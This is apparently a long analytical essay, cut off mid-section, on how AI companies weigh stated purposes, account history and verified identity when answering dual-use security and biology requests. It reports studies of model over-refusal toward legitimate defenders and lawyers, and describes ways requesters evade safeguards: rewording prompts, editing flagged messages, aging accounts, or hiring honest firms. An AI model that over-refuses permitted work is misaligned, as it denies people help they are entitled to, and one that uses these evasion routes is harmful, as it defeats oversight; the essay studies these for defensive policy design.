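Of the 53 prompts from real conversations that Kim and colleagues classed as defensive, about a third concerned fraud. Some users wanted a reply to a scammer's email, written as if from a potential victim, that would waste the scammer's time. Without the explanation, this would be a request for help deceiving someone, but the explanation lets the model write a reply that suits the stated purpose and is not much use for anything else.

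This arrangement fails for the server question because the person asking may be a hired tester. A tester can honestly say "I have permission to break in", and the tester needs the same answer the intruder wants.

### Careless and candid users

The cheap-talk argument is about people who choose their words to get the best response, and some people don't bother to. The table uses invented figures to show what happens if a few malicious requesters admit their purpose and the other malicious requesters are slightly less likely than legitimate ones to give a good reason. As before, one request in 10,000 is malicious.

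| What the request says | Share of legitimate requests | Share of malicious requests | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the sender is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protective purpose | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 1 in 15,000 |
| No purpose | 69.99% | 75% | 1.07 | About 1 in 9,300 |
| A harmful purpose | 0.01% | 5% | 500 | About 1 in 21 |

An admission of bad intent is strong evidence because legitimate requesters almost never write one, except as a joke or a test. A claim of good intent is much weaker evidence. It would make malice ten times less likely only if administrators made the claim ten times as often as intruders, which is unlikely because anyone can type it.

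Candid requests are easy to find, at least for minor misconduct. Kim and colleagues' examples include a user banned from Reddit who asked how to get around the ban, and another who wanted to unblock websites on a school laptop. Meta's Llama 4 sometimes supplied the workaround for such requests. Three other models, used as judges, disagreed about how many of ten attempts were failures of this kind, counting one, three and five.

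Other users gave a respectable purpose for a risky request. One asked for a list of browser exploits, saying they wanted to fix them, and another asked for help making a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "for educational purposes". The researchers classed both requests as harmful because of what the answers could be used for. That is a reasonable way to judge the content, but either user may have been telling the truth.

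Some people also dislike lying, even when it would help them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to settings where people can withhold information but can't misstate it. Typing a sentence to a chatbot is close to cheap talk, since a user who lies will probably feel some discomfort at most.

Users may not stay careless either. *Open Problems with Claude's Constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a user who claims to be a nurse to argue that people will discover which claims work and tell others, so in the long run a model can trust only signals that are hard to fake. The post recommends choosing a rule that still works when users largely know what it is, which rules out believing anyone who claims to be a nurse.

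### A benchmark of matched purposes

None of this shows how models treat stated purposes now. *OpenSafeIntent* tests that by keeping a task fixed and changing the purpose. Its 805 prompts are divided into 115 sets, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version.

GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, in several stages:

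1. Both models took unsafe prompts from an existing dataset, summarised the underlying task without its operational details, and labelled the type of harm and the type of help requested. The researchers kept only the examples on which the two models agreed.
2. GPT-5.4 invented more tasks for combinations of harm and help that had too few examples.
3. It then wrote the three versions of each task, keeping the subject, level of detail and difficulty the same.
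4. Claude classified the apparent intent of every prompt. GPT-5.4 rewrote those that came across as too innocent or too malicious, and the researchers dropped any set that still failed.
5. After further checks for unnatural wording and near-duplicates, GPT-5.4 wrote the paraphrases.

Four computer science undergraduates then reviewed the sets. They accepted the intent labels for all the benign and malicious prompts and for 97.8% of the dual-use ones, and they thought 92.8% sounded human.

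Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers of 20 models for helpfulness and harm. One measure of safety is the share of all answers that are safe. A stricter measure counts a set of three versions only if the answers to all three are safe.

A model's average safety across prompts can differ greatly from its share of fully safe sets, in which it answers all three versions of a task safely. If two models each answer two-thirds of the prompts safely, one that fails on every malicious prompt and nothing else has no fully safe sets, while one that fails on all three versions of a third of the tasks has 67%. In the results, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe across whole sets more often.

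The stricter score still doesn't show which version caused the failure. The distinction matters because a model that helps with the malicious version does so despite an admission of bad intent, the best evidence the text could provide.

The benchmark also combines safety and helpfulness into a score called utility. Unsafe answers score 0, and safe answers score from 0 to 1 depending on how helpful they are. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. A score of 1 is not a realistic target, because there is often little a model can safely do for someone who has announced a harmful plan.

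A fairer measure leaves out the malicious prompts and takes the lower of the benign and dual-use scores for each task. GPT-5.4 scores 0.62 on this measure, and the average model scores 0.44. When a model answered both versions safely, its utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. Most of the loss on ambiguous requests therefore came from unsafe answers, and little from overcautious ones.

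### Small changes in wording and in the answer

Paraphrasing a dual-use prompt doesn't change its stated purpose, so it shouldn't change whether the answer is safe. The researchers gave each model five wordings of every dual-use prompt. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the tasks and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the other 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. An intruder could exploit this by rephrasing the question a few times, without lying.

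The kind of answer mattered too. The researchers sorted answers to dual-use prompts by how they handled the request, and the grader judged how many of each kind were unsafe.

| Kind of answer | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| High-level discussion of the requested topic | 58% |
| Concrete help after turning the request into a safer task | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52% |

Surprisingly, high-level answers did no better than direct ones. The paper's explanation is that an answer can leave out the steps and still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. For the server question, a general overview might list where such servers usually fail, which is most of what an intruder needs to get started. A reframed answer might instead explain in detail how to update the server and confirm that the update worked.

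However, the models chose how to answer, and they may have been vaguest about the most dangerous prompts, so the figures don't prove that reframing a given answer would cut its risk by two-thirds. They are still a good reason to doubt that vagueness is enough. This matters for safe completion, a training method that aims for useful but limited answers.

The researchers also took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked that model what sort of response would be appropriate. Sometimes the model chose an unrestricted answer, so it had missed the risk. Other times it chose a limited answer or a refusal, although it had given neither the first time. GPT-5.4's failures were often of this second kind. A better reading of the stated purpose would not have helped much in those cases, because the model could already tell that the request needed care.

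Even the unsafe rates may be too low. The undergraduates rated one model's answers (Llama 3.3 70B) to 120 prompts on a harm scale from 0 to 3, and the automatic grader scored the dual-use answers 0.71 points lower on average than they did. The paper therefore advises against reading much into small differences between models.

A more basic limit is that the benchmark measures how well models respond to the purpose expressed in the text, not whether they can detect what a person intends. The three versions of each task differ in that expressed purpose, but GPT-5.4 wrote them all, so no version came from someone who intended to use the answer. An intruder who has the choice will send the benign version, and a model with a perfect score would still give full help.

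### What a reason gets the requester

Models respond to stated reasons. *Let Them Down Easy!* tested nine models on 45 innocent-sounding queries, each presented alone, with a benign reason and with a malicious one. One query asked for classic jokes. In the benign scenario, the person was a humorist putting together a light-hearted book, and in the malicious one, they wanted jokes to offend certain groups. The models often complied when the reason was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious.

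For these queries, most of the six answer-scoring programs that the researchers tested, of the kind used in training, also favoured full or partial answers when the stated purpose was benign and refusals when it was malicious. Training can therefore reward a model for taking the stated purpose at face value. This does no harm when the user really is writing a joke book, but it gives people with harmful plans an incentive to invent a benign purpose.

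Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, looked at longer justifications. They had a model write 1,290 cases in which a user wants help breaking a rule. In most, the user's account shows that the rule is unjust or absurd, that whoever imposed it had no right to, or that the user has a good reason for an exception. The control cases involve fair rules. Across 18 model configurations, models gave usable help in 24.6% of the justified cases and 4.2% of the control cases.

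A good justification made help about six times as common, but three-quarters of the users who had one still got no help. The models had often detected the justification. In more than half of these cases, the response discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed but didn't give the user a way around it.

Pattison and colleagues treat this as a failure of moral reasoning. That is fair if the user's story is true, as it always is in their dataset. A deployed model will receive the same stories from people who made them up. Giving an unverified story less weight makes sense when the answer could do serious damage, and the results fit that policy to some extent. The gap between justified and control cases was 33 percentage points when the answer required no independently dangerous knowledge, and 9 points when it did. The comparison is rough because the control cases involve different rules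 and are not the same requests without the justification.

A model that helps more often is not necessarily better at weighing reasons. Grok-4 helped in 58% of the justified cases, more than any other model, but it also helped in about a third of the control cases.

### When a claim of authority backfires

Saying who you are can make a refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 prompts that students wrote while defending live computer systems in a US competition, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused or gave only evasive help on 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation (such as "I'm on the blue team", meaning the defending side) and on 11.6% of those that didn't.

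When the researchers removed the claim of authorisation from the prompts that contained it, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the claim itself seems to have caused much of the gap in refusal rates. Students may also have been more likely to mention authorisation when they were asking for something alarming, which could explain part of the gap.

Newer work supports the same conclusion, at least for small models. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that a law office could run on its own computers. They gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an opening claim to be a defence lawyer or counsel at a supreme court. The claims significantly increased refusals in three models and hardly affected Qwen 3. Two of the three refused more often after a claim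 of legal authority than after an opening that told them to ignore their usual restrictions.

The researchers then used paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 refused to extract key information from 19% of the English versions when the user made no claim, and from 69% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. With another model, Apertus, the same claim raised refusals from about 1% to 19% in French but only to 2.5% in German. A claim to work for a court is unlikely to be much stronger evidence of malice in French than in German.

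But distrust of such claims could be rational. Judging by the rates that Campbell and colleagues report, only about 6% of the students' prompts mentioned authorisation, presumably because people with permission rarely think to say so. If 30% of attackers' prompts claimed authorisation, the claim would be five times as common among attackers, and a model would be right to treat it as a warning sign. Since all the prompts came from defenders, the study can't show how often attackers make the claim. A model that has learned to be suspicious from examples of jailbreaks may have a poor estimate of how often honest people make the same claim.

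The humorist probably fared better than the lawyers partly because the book made clear what the answer was for, while a job title shows only who is asking. This is a guess, because the studies used different models and prompts. If it is right, an administrator would do better to describe the repair than to insist on being authorised.

### A lie and its consequences

A stated purpose can affect who is to blame. Anthropic tells Claude to consider how likely harm is, given the plausible reasons behind a request, and how responsible Claude would be for it, for example if someone had deceived it. Claude's constitution considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks into a house.

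This is a sensible way to judge conduct, and an intruder who lies about running the server deserves most of the blame for the break-in. But the break-in harms the server's owner just as much, whoever is to blame. A company that wants its operating domain to limit break-ins has to consider how many intruders would make the same claim, however well the claim would excuse the model afterwards.

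## What history and verified identity add

When a company can't rely on what requesters write about themselves, it can look for evidence outside the request. If the administrator has a verified employer and a contract that names the server, and the intruder has neither, the company has a reason to answer the administrator and refuse the intruder. The table lists six kinds of evidence, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to fake.

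| Signal | What faking it takes | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | A few more messages | What the requester has asked and shown so far | Whether any of it is true |
| Account history | Months of ordinary use, or a stolen account | How the account has behaved | Who is using it today, and why |
| Organisation | A registered company, or a job at a real one | Who the requester works for | What this employee wants |
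| Verified identity | A forged document or a willing accomplice | Who the person is | Their role and their plans |
| Professional certification | Passing an exam, or borrowing someone's name | Skill and training | What they will use the skill for |
| Authorisation for a target | The owner's consent, or a forgery that nobody checks | Permission to test particular machines | What they will do with the findings |

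### From chat logs to contracts

The safeguard classifiers on Claude Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. An administrator who has pasted in a week of server logs therefore looks different from a stranger who asks one blunt question. But users choose what to paste. Anthropic also tells users whose conversations keep triggering a classifier that editing the earlier message often helps, and this advice is as useful to an intruder as to a frustrated programmer.

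Anthropic also uses "a range of account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests. The help page doesn't list them, but account age and past flags are plausible candidates. A patient intruder could spend three months asking about backups to build a good record. Most probably wouldn't bother, so a long, ordinary history is some evidence of legitimate intent.

An organisation is harder to invent. Companies that apply to the Cyber Verification Program give Anthropic their legal name, address and registration number. A small testing firm that wants permission for offensive work must have been registered for at least a year if it has no better credentials. This delays an attacker who sets up a company for a single attack, but they could still get a job at an existing one.

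Checking a photo ID against a live selfie establishes a person's name but reveals little about their plans. The check works mainly as a deterrent, because someone who has shown ID knows that the police could find them later. It deters people less if they live where no police force would look for them.

An offensive security certification such as OSCP shows that its holder knows how to break into systems, a skill an intruder might also have. It still offers some reassurance, because it suggests that the holder has a career to lose.

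Of these signals, permission for a particular target comes closest to settling the server question. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That confirmation shows that a team has a sensible procedure, but not that the owner of a given server has agreed. A stricter check seems feasible, because Anthropic already has some cloud customers run a command to prove that they administer the account they are linking. A similar command could prove control of the target server, but an intruder who had already broken in might be able to run it, and a disgruntled administrator certainly could.

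### Wybitul's case for access controls

Wybitul argues that AI companies should build their safeguards around the signals that are hard to fake, since an adversary can invent the context that safety training and classifiers now rely on. Better resistance to jailbreaks doesn't solve this, because an ambiguous request may involve no trick at all. Wybitul therefore proposes refusing sensitive categories of knowledge by default and opening them to users who pass a check. The scheme has four steps:

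1. With help from experts, the company sorts sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk.
2. It attaches a check to each category. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need an ID check, and questions about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certification.
3. As the model writes an answer, the system works out which category the answer belongs to.
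4. If the user lacks the right credential, the response depends on the risk and on how confident the classification is. It can range from extra logging to a refusal that names the check the user would have to pass.

In this scheme, the classifier only has to recognise content, which classifiers do fairly well, and the credential supplies the information about the person. Someone who splits a forbidden question into mundane ones would still need credentials for any that fall into a restricted category.

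Wybitul argues that access controls are a strict improvement when a company applies them only to requests it would otherwise refuse, because users who dislike verification are no worse off and everyone else gains an option. This is true when the scheme starts, but a company that can send professionals to a verification page may later feel freer to block more requests by default, which would leave people who can't or won't verify worse off.

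Restricting answers that are currently available burdens users from the start. Wybitul estimated this burden for pathogen biology by imagining a badly calibrated system that demanded verification for every query on the subject, and calculated that 0.85% of all queries would require verification. The figure comes from a million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul added up the shares of topics whose names contained strings such as "virus", "genom" or "immune", after excluding likely false matches such as "nutri". A similar search for biology of any kind gave 2.98%.

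Wybitul treats the 0.85% as an upper bound, since a real system would be more selective, and thinks companies would probably accept that rate. For comparison, he cites Constitutional Classifiers, an existing safeguard that wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries. His keyword search does seem to overcount, because it would include ordinary questions about cells and neurons. But the data left out business customers, and drug companies presumably do much of their work on business accounts. Even if the average over all users is 0.85%, a virologist could still face friction on nearly every question.

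The paper acknowledges several other limits. Some dangerous knowledge may consist of pieces that are each needed for harmless work, some credentials may be too hard to get, and classifiers will misclassify some answers. Linking real names to requests creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and some countries don't issue the certifications the scheme would rely on. No one has tested the proposed classification methods on these risk categories. The proposal is persuasive about where to look for evidence, but it gives less attention to certified people with bad intentions.

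### The access programmes in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now run verified access schemes much like the one Wybitul described. People who have passed checks on their identity, employer or authorisation get wider permissions.

Trusted Access for Cyber began as a remedy for accounts that OpenAI's automated monitors had flagged. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for developers using the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, explains that the monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Owners of affected accounts could get the full model back by joining the scheme, which involved verifying their identity. OpenAI hoped that very few people would need to join. It recognised that the scheme wouldn't suit everyone, and planned to replace account-level safety checks with request-level ones in most cases.

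An account-level check can use months of history, but one alarming question may restrict a developer's ordinary work for some time afterwards. Checking each request separately avoids that restriction, but a check that used only the request would again treat the administrator and the intruder alike.

By June 2026 OpenAI's scheme had three levels: GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised offensive work. The scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers above the standard one, Blue and Red, which cover many models. Approval alone doesn't reduce refusals. An organisation's administrator must enable access for particular users or projects, and someone must then turn Daybreak on for the request, since it is off by default. The extra permission therefore applies at the level of the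 request, but this doesn't show that OpenAI has made the planned change to its safety checks.

OpenAI decides whom to admit based on identity and trust checks, risk, intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The intended use is still a stated purpose, but a reviewer who knows where the applicant works can at least judge whether it is plausible.

Anthropic's programme has to serve a larger share of security professionals because its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, as *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges. The table compares the tiers.

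| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, checking patches | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Businesses |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations |
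| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users |

The administrator with the server question would probably need only Blue or Defense Access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. It wants evidence for Red Team Access, such as certifications, a redacted test report or credit for discovering a published flaw. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

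Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier. OpenAI's members must agree not to carry out dual-use work with malicious intent or without proper authorisation. OpenAI's rule also covers unstated intent, but it works mainly as a promise that gives OpenAI grounds to remove a member if it later discovers their purpose.

Access is narrower in biology. In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government, and had just enrolled the first participants. Through the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program, Anthropic gives verified organisations its most capable models for internal research. These include Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations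 and people it has vetted, so the two products differ mainly in who can use them.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things. These checks can establish that a laboratory is well run, but they leave the laboratory to supervise the scientist using the model.

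### What verification does to the odds

As an invented example, suppose that half of legitimate security requests come from verified accounts but only 5% of malicious ones do. Verification is then ten times as common among legitimate requests. The table splits the million requests from the earlier example by whether the account is verified. The detector still catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones.

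| | All requests | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 999,900 | 499,950 | 499,950 |
| Malicious requests | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Chance that a request is malicious | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 5,300 |
| Chance that a flagged request is malicious | About 1 in 106 | About 1 in 1,050 | About 1 in 56 |

A flagged request from a verified user is about a tenth as likely to be malicious as a flagged request from the whole group. If the company refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 1,050 legitimate requests from verified users for each malicious one, compared with 105 across the whole group. To keep the ratio at 105 to one, it would have to block verified users only on a signal with a likelihood ratio of about 950 instead of 95, which is the case for giving them a looser threshold.

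The argument assumes that a malicious request does the same harm in either group. If verified users get a stronger model whose misuse would do ten times as much damage, the expected harm from answering a flagged request is the same as before, and there is no longer a case for a looser threshold. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence at the higher tiers.

The detector may also perform differently in the two groups, because professional testers imitate attackers. If it wrongly flagged 20% of verified users' legitimate requests, only about one in 21,000 of their flagged requests would be malicious. Blocking flagged requests would then mostly stop verified users from doing the work they were verified to do.

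As legitimate users get verified and leave the general group, malicious requests make up a larger share of those that remain. In the example calculation, that share nearly doubles, which is a reason to set a stricter threshold for unverified users.

It is hard to say how large these effects are in practice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides to their programmes don't give the number of members, rejected applicants or cases of misuse, so outsiders can't use them to check whether verification cuts the base rate tenfold or hardly at all. The best enrolment figures are for Project Glasswing, the separate scheme through which Anthropic first shared its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports an extension from roughly 50 initial partners to about 150 more organisations. It also reports that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, which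 is some evidence of the scheme's benefit but doesn't show how often access was misused.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and resale

Verifying identity helps least against misuse by people who are who they claim to be. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) also described multiple blocked accounts. Using Claude in these ways doesn't prove that the scientists planned to develop weapons. But a genuine scientist would pass most checks on identity and employment, so those checks alone might not have kept such people out.

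OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that identification and use-case information won't prevent all misuse, and OpenAI also relies on other safeguards. Anthropic requires the employers of members in its two higher tiers to run background checks, and it limits Red Team Access to people on the team named in the application. A background check covers only past conduct, so it can't reveal a first offence, and an insider who turns against an employer may well have a clean record.

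Stolen accounts can make this calculation wrong. The verified group in the example sends five malicious requests in about half a million. If thieves using stolen accounts sent another 45, the rate would return to one in 10,000, and the company would no longer have a reason for its looser threshold.

Both companies have tightened security for this reason. Since October 2026, OpenAI has required individual members to register a physical security key, which holds a login credential that nobody can copy to another device. Anthropic's Defense Access currently accepts programming keys only if they expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it won't accept them at all. These rules help establish that the person using the account is the one who passed the check. They offer less protection against an intruder who has taken over a computer where a member is already signed in.

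A member could also pass access on to others. OpenAI bans resale and doesn't let members build Daybreak into products for outside customers. Anthropic allows some outside use but approves each service separately. In an approved "managed service", the security firm's staff run the model, and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic has also begun accepting applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

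This caution makes sense because, when a firm works for a client, the client is the requester. An intruder could hire an honest testing firm, claim to own the server, and wait for the report. The firm itself would pass every check, and the break-in would depend on whether the firm had verified who owned the server.

Third-party platforms will make such cases more common. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 would soon be available in partners' cyber defence tools. Customers who want Defense or Red Team Access on another company's platform have to link their own accounts and apply to Anthropic, so on that route, at least, Anthropic still checks the person using the model.

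### Privacy and unequal access

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's verified-access programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without their usual filters. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days, and people may review requests that its automated systems flag. Some organisations have exemptions, and Anthropic is developing a system that would store the data on infrastructure the customer controls.

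Monitoring is a reasonable answer to the insider problem, since it is one of the few ways to notice a verified person doing something unexpected. But a log that links named testers to unrepaired flaws in their employers' systems would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

Access is also unequal. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. Anthropic requires a paid plan, and OpenAI requires individuals to have both a paid plan and the physical key. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. It also removed some individual members' access because of a technical error in its verification process, then asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

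Some of the exclusions are deliberate. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert an organisation's access or legally compel the organisation to share it, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These judgements about where the capability might end up may be sensible, but an honest defender in a country that raises such concerns can't do much to change the result.

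AI companies' decisions about access also affect competition among security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that these firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depend on which models AI companies let them use. A firm with Red Team Access can offer its clients work that an equally honest rival without it can't.

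The people left outside are not a random sample, and many have good reasons to ask about security. A 17-year-old who maintains widely used open-source software can't join Daybreak as an individual. As adult maintainers join, the 17-year-old remains in a group where each flag is a little more likely to indicate malice, which gives the company more reason to refuse.

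## Why signals of malice change when they are used

A company that finds that intruders mostly use new accounts may start refusing risky questions from new accounts. Some intruders will notice and open accounts months ahead, and an account's age will then be weaker evidence about who is using it. Carmakers don't have this problem with rain, because setting a car to hand back control at 4 millimetres an hour doesn't affect how hard it rains.

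*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), an economics paper about how employers judge applicants, distinguishes indices from signals. An index is an observable attribute that people can't change at will, such as age. A signal is one that they can change, usually by spending money, time or effort, such as education. Rainfall and road type are like indices. The wording of a request is a signal, and so are most of the observable features that a company might use as proxies for intent.

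### A spam filter and its opponent

Email filters caught spam well at first, until spammers learned what the filters looked for. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer gains whenever a message gets through but loses something with every change made to it. Disguising a message is therefore worthwhile only if the gain from getting through exceeds the smallest loss needed to get it past the filter. The spammer can also disguise a message only so far, because an advertisement that no longer helps to sell the product is worthless to the spammer.

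The researchers tried this on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The spammer gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost one for each edit.

| Filter and messages | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate messages flagged, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, edited spam | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects the edits, edited spam | 93 | 0 |

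The ordinary filter went from catching four-fifths of the spam to catching none. The improved filter recovered by calculating, for each message, which spam a sensible spammer would have turned into that message and how common such spam was. It also raised fewer false alarms, because spammers had stopped sending unedited spam, so a message that looked like unedited spam was probably legitimate.

Recovery isn't always this complete. When the researchers allowed a different kind of edit, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the improved one missed 164. They also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer and the filter each adapting to the other. In the version they tested, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, because the features that made a message look innocent in one round made it look suspicious in the next.

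The game assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows exactly how the original filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the second assumption unrealistic, but they show that attackers can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to defeat them.

Dalvi and colleagues also had correctly labeled messages, because a person who reads an email can usually tell whether it is spam. To build the same kind of filter for intent, a company would need records of which past requests came from intruders, and it has none.

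### When a proxy stops working

A proxy for intent can fail in the same way. Suppose 80% of legitimate requesters and 20% of malicious ones have accounts at least three months old, and the company starts answering the server question only for these accounts. At first, the rule blocks 80% of malicious requesters and 20% of legitimate ones.

Malicious requesters with new accounts can then get older ones. The time and trouble this takes is equivalent to between $0 and $100, distributed evenly across these requesters. Each one gets an older account if the answer is worth more to them than that amount. Legitimate requesters don't change their behavior.

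| What the answer is worth to a malicious requester | Malicious requesters with older accounts | Likelihood ratio of an older account |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | 0.25 |
| $25 | 40% | 0.5 |
| $50 | 60% | 0.75 |
| $75 | 80% | 1 |
| $100 | 100% | 1.25 |

At $75, older accounts are equally common in both groups, so the proxy no longer separates them. The total variation distance, which limits how well any detector can do, has fallen from 0.6 to 0. At $100, every malicious requester has an older account, so the rule blocks only legitimate requesters.

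The company's original measurements were correct, but they described how people behaved before the rule existed. The first column also matters, because answers become more valuable as models improve. A proxy that works for a weak model may fail for a stronger one even if it is just as hard to fake.

### Raising the bar

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that pupils do better at school if their parents own more books. If a school used this to select pupils, parents could fill their attics with unread books. In the paper's game, a "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting people, and a "Contestant" then decides whether to pay to change their features. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the Contestant will pay anything less than 2 to move from rejection to acceptance.

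When changing a score has a simple, known cost, the Jury's best response is to keep the score and raise the threshold. Suppose books cost $10 each and every family values a school place at $500. A family will buy up to 49 books to get in. If the school wants the families who originally owned more than 100, it should require 150. Those families get in, although one that started with 110 has to buy 40 useless books first.

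Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the costs of gaming was somewhat wrong. But with more complicated costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under an assumption similar to P ≠ NP, that it can be infeasible to find even a rule that is merely better than those close to it.

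Raising the bar works only if the higher bar is hard to reach. Books cost money, but an intruder can reword a question in a few seconds. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the right decision depends on a person's original features, so two families with the same number of books deserve the same result. The administrator and the intruder start with the same text but deserve different results, so the company cannot put the bar in the right place even if nobody fakes anything.

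Hardt and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably avoid this problem by keeping their rules secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. Secrecy also harms honest users, who can't tell when a safeguard has affected them. Anthropic's policy was to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling the user, on some requests about developing advanced language models. According to the blogger Willison, the company said after an outcry in June 2026 that it would visibly send such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Honest users can now see when this happens, but so can anyone testing the safeguard's limits.

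### Signals that are costly to fake

Spence's paper explains how a signal can stay informative even when everyone knows its value. In its main example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell which are which. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but reaching level *y* costs the workers worth 2 only *y*/2, while it costs the others *y*.

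The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain bar and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the bar raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't try to reach it if it is above 1. The more productive ones still will if it is below 2, since education costs them half as much. Any bar between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the employer's experience keeps confirming the rule.

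Both groups in the example gain the same amount from reaching the bar, but requesters may not. Suppose some proof of legitimacy also costs intruders twice as much as administrators, but an answer is worth 3 to an intruder and 1 to an administrator. A bar that deters intruders must cost them more than 3, so it would cost administrators more than 1.5, which is more than the answer is worth to them. A two-to-one difference in cost is enough only if the answer is worth less than twice as much to the intruder as to the administrator.

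A signal also has to be easier to get for people who have the quality it is meant to show. Spence points out that an attribute can be a useful signal for one job and useless for another. A certificate in offensive security is easier for skilled people to earn, whether or not they are honest, whereas the server owner's written consent is easier for honest testers to get because they only have to ask for it.

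Faking a signal can also lead to a penalty later, if someone checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent some assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than getting the loan. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, lying has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. If the lender detects 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential instead.

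An intruder can't qualify for access honestly, so the checks would have to make giving up a better choice than cheating. Whether they do depends as much on the penalty for being caught as on the chance of being caught. Losing a free account that took two minutes to open is hardly a penalty, but someone who has verified their identity could lose their access, their job and possibly their freedom.

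Checking sometimes leads to false accusations against honest people, so more of it isn't always better. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, people are best off overall when there is just enough checking to deter faking. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while someone who cares about everyone's welfare prefers milder penalties and more detection. AI companies may have the same incentive as the firm, since banning an account is much cheaper than investigating it.

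### A limit on fast filters

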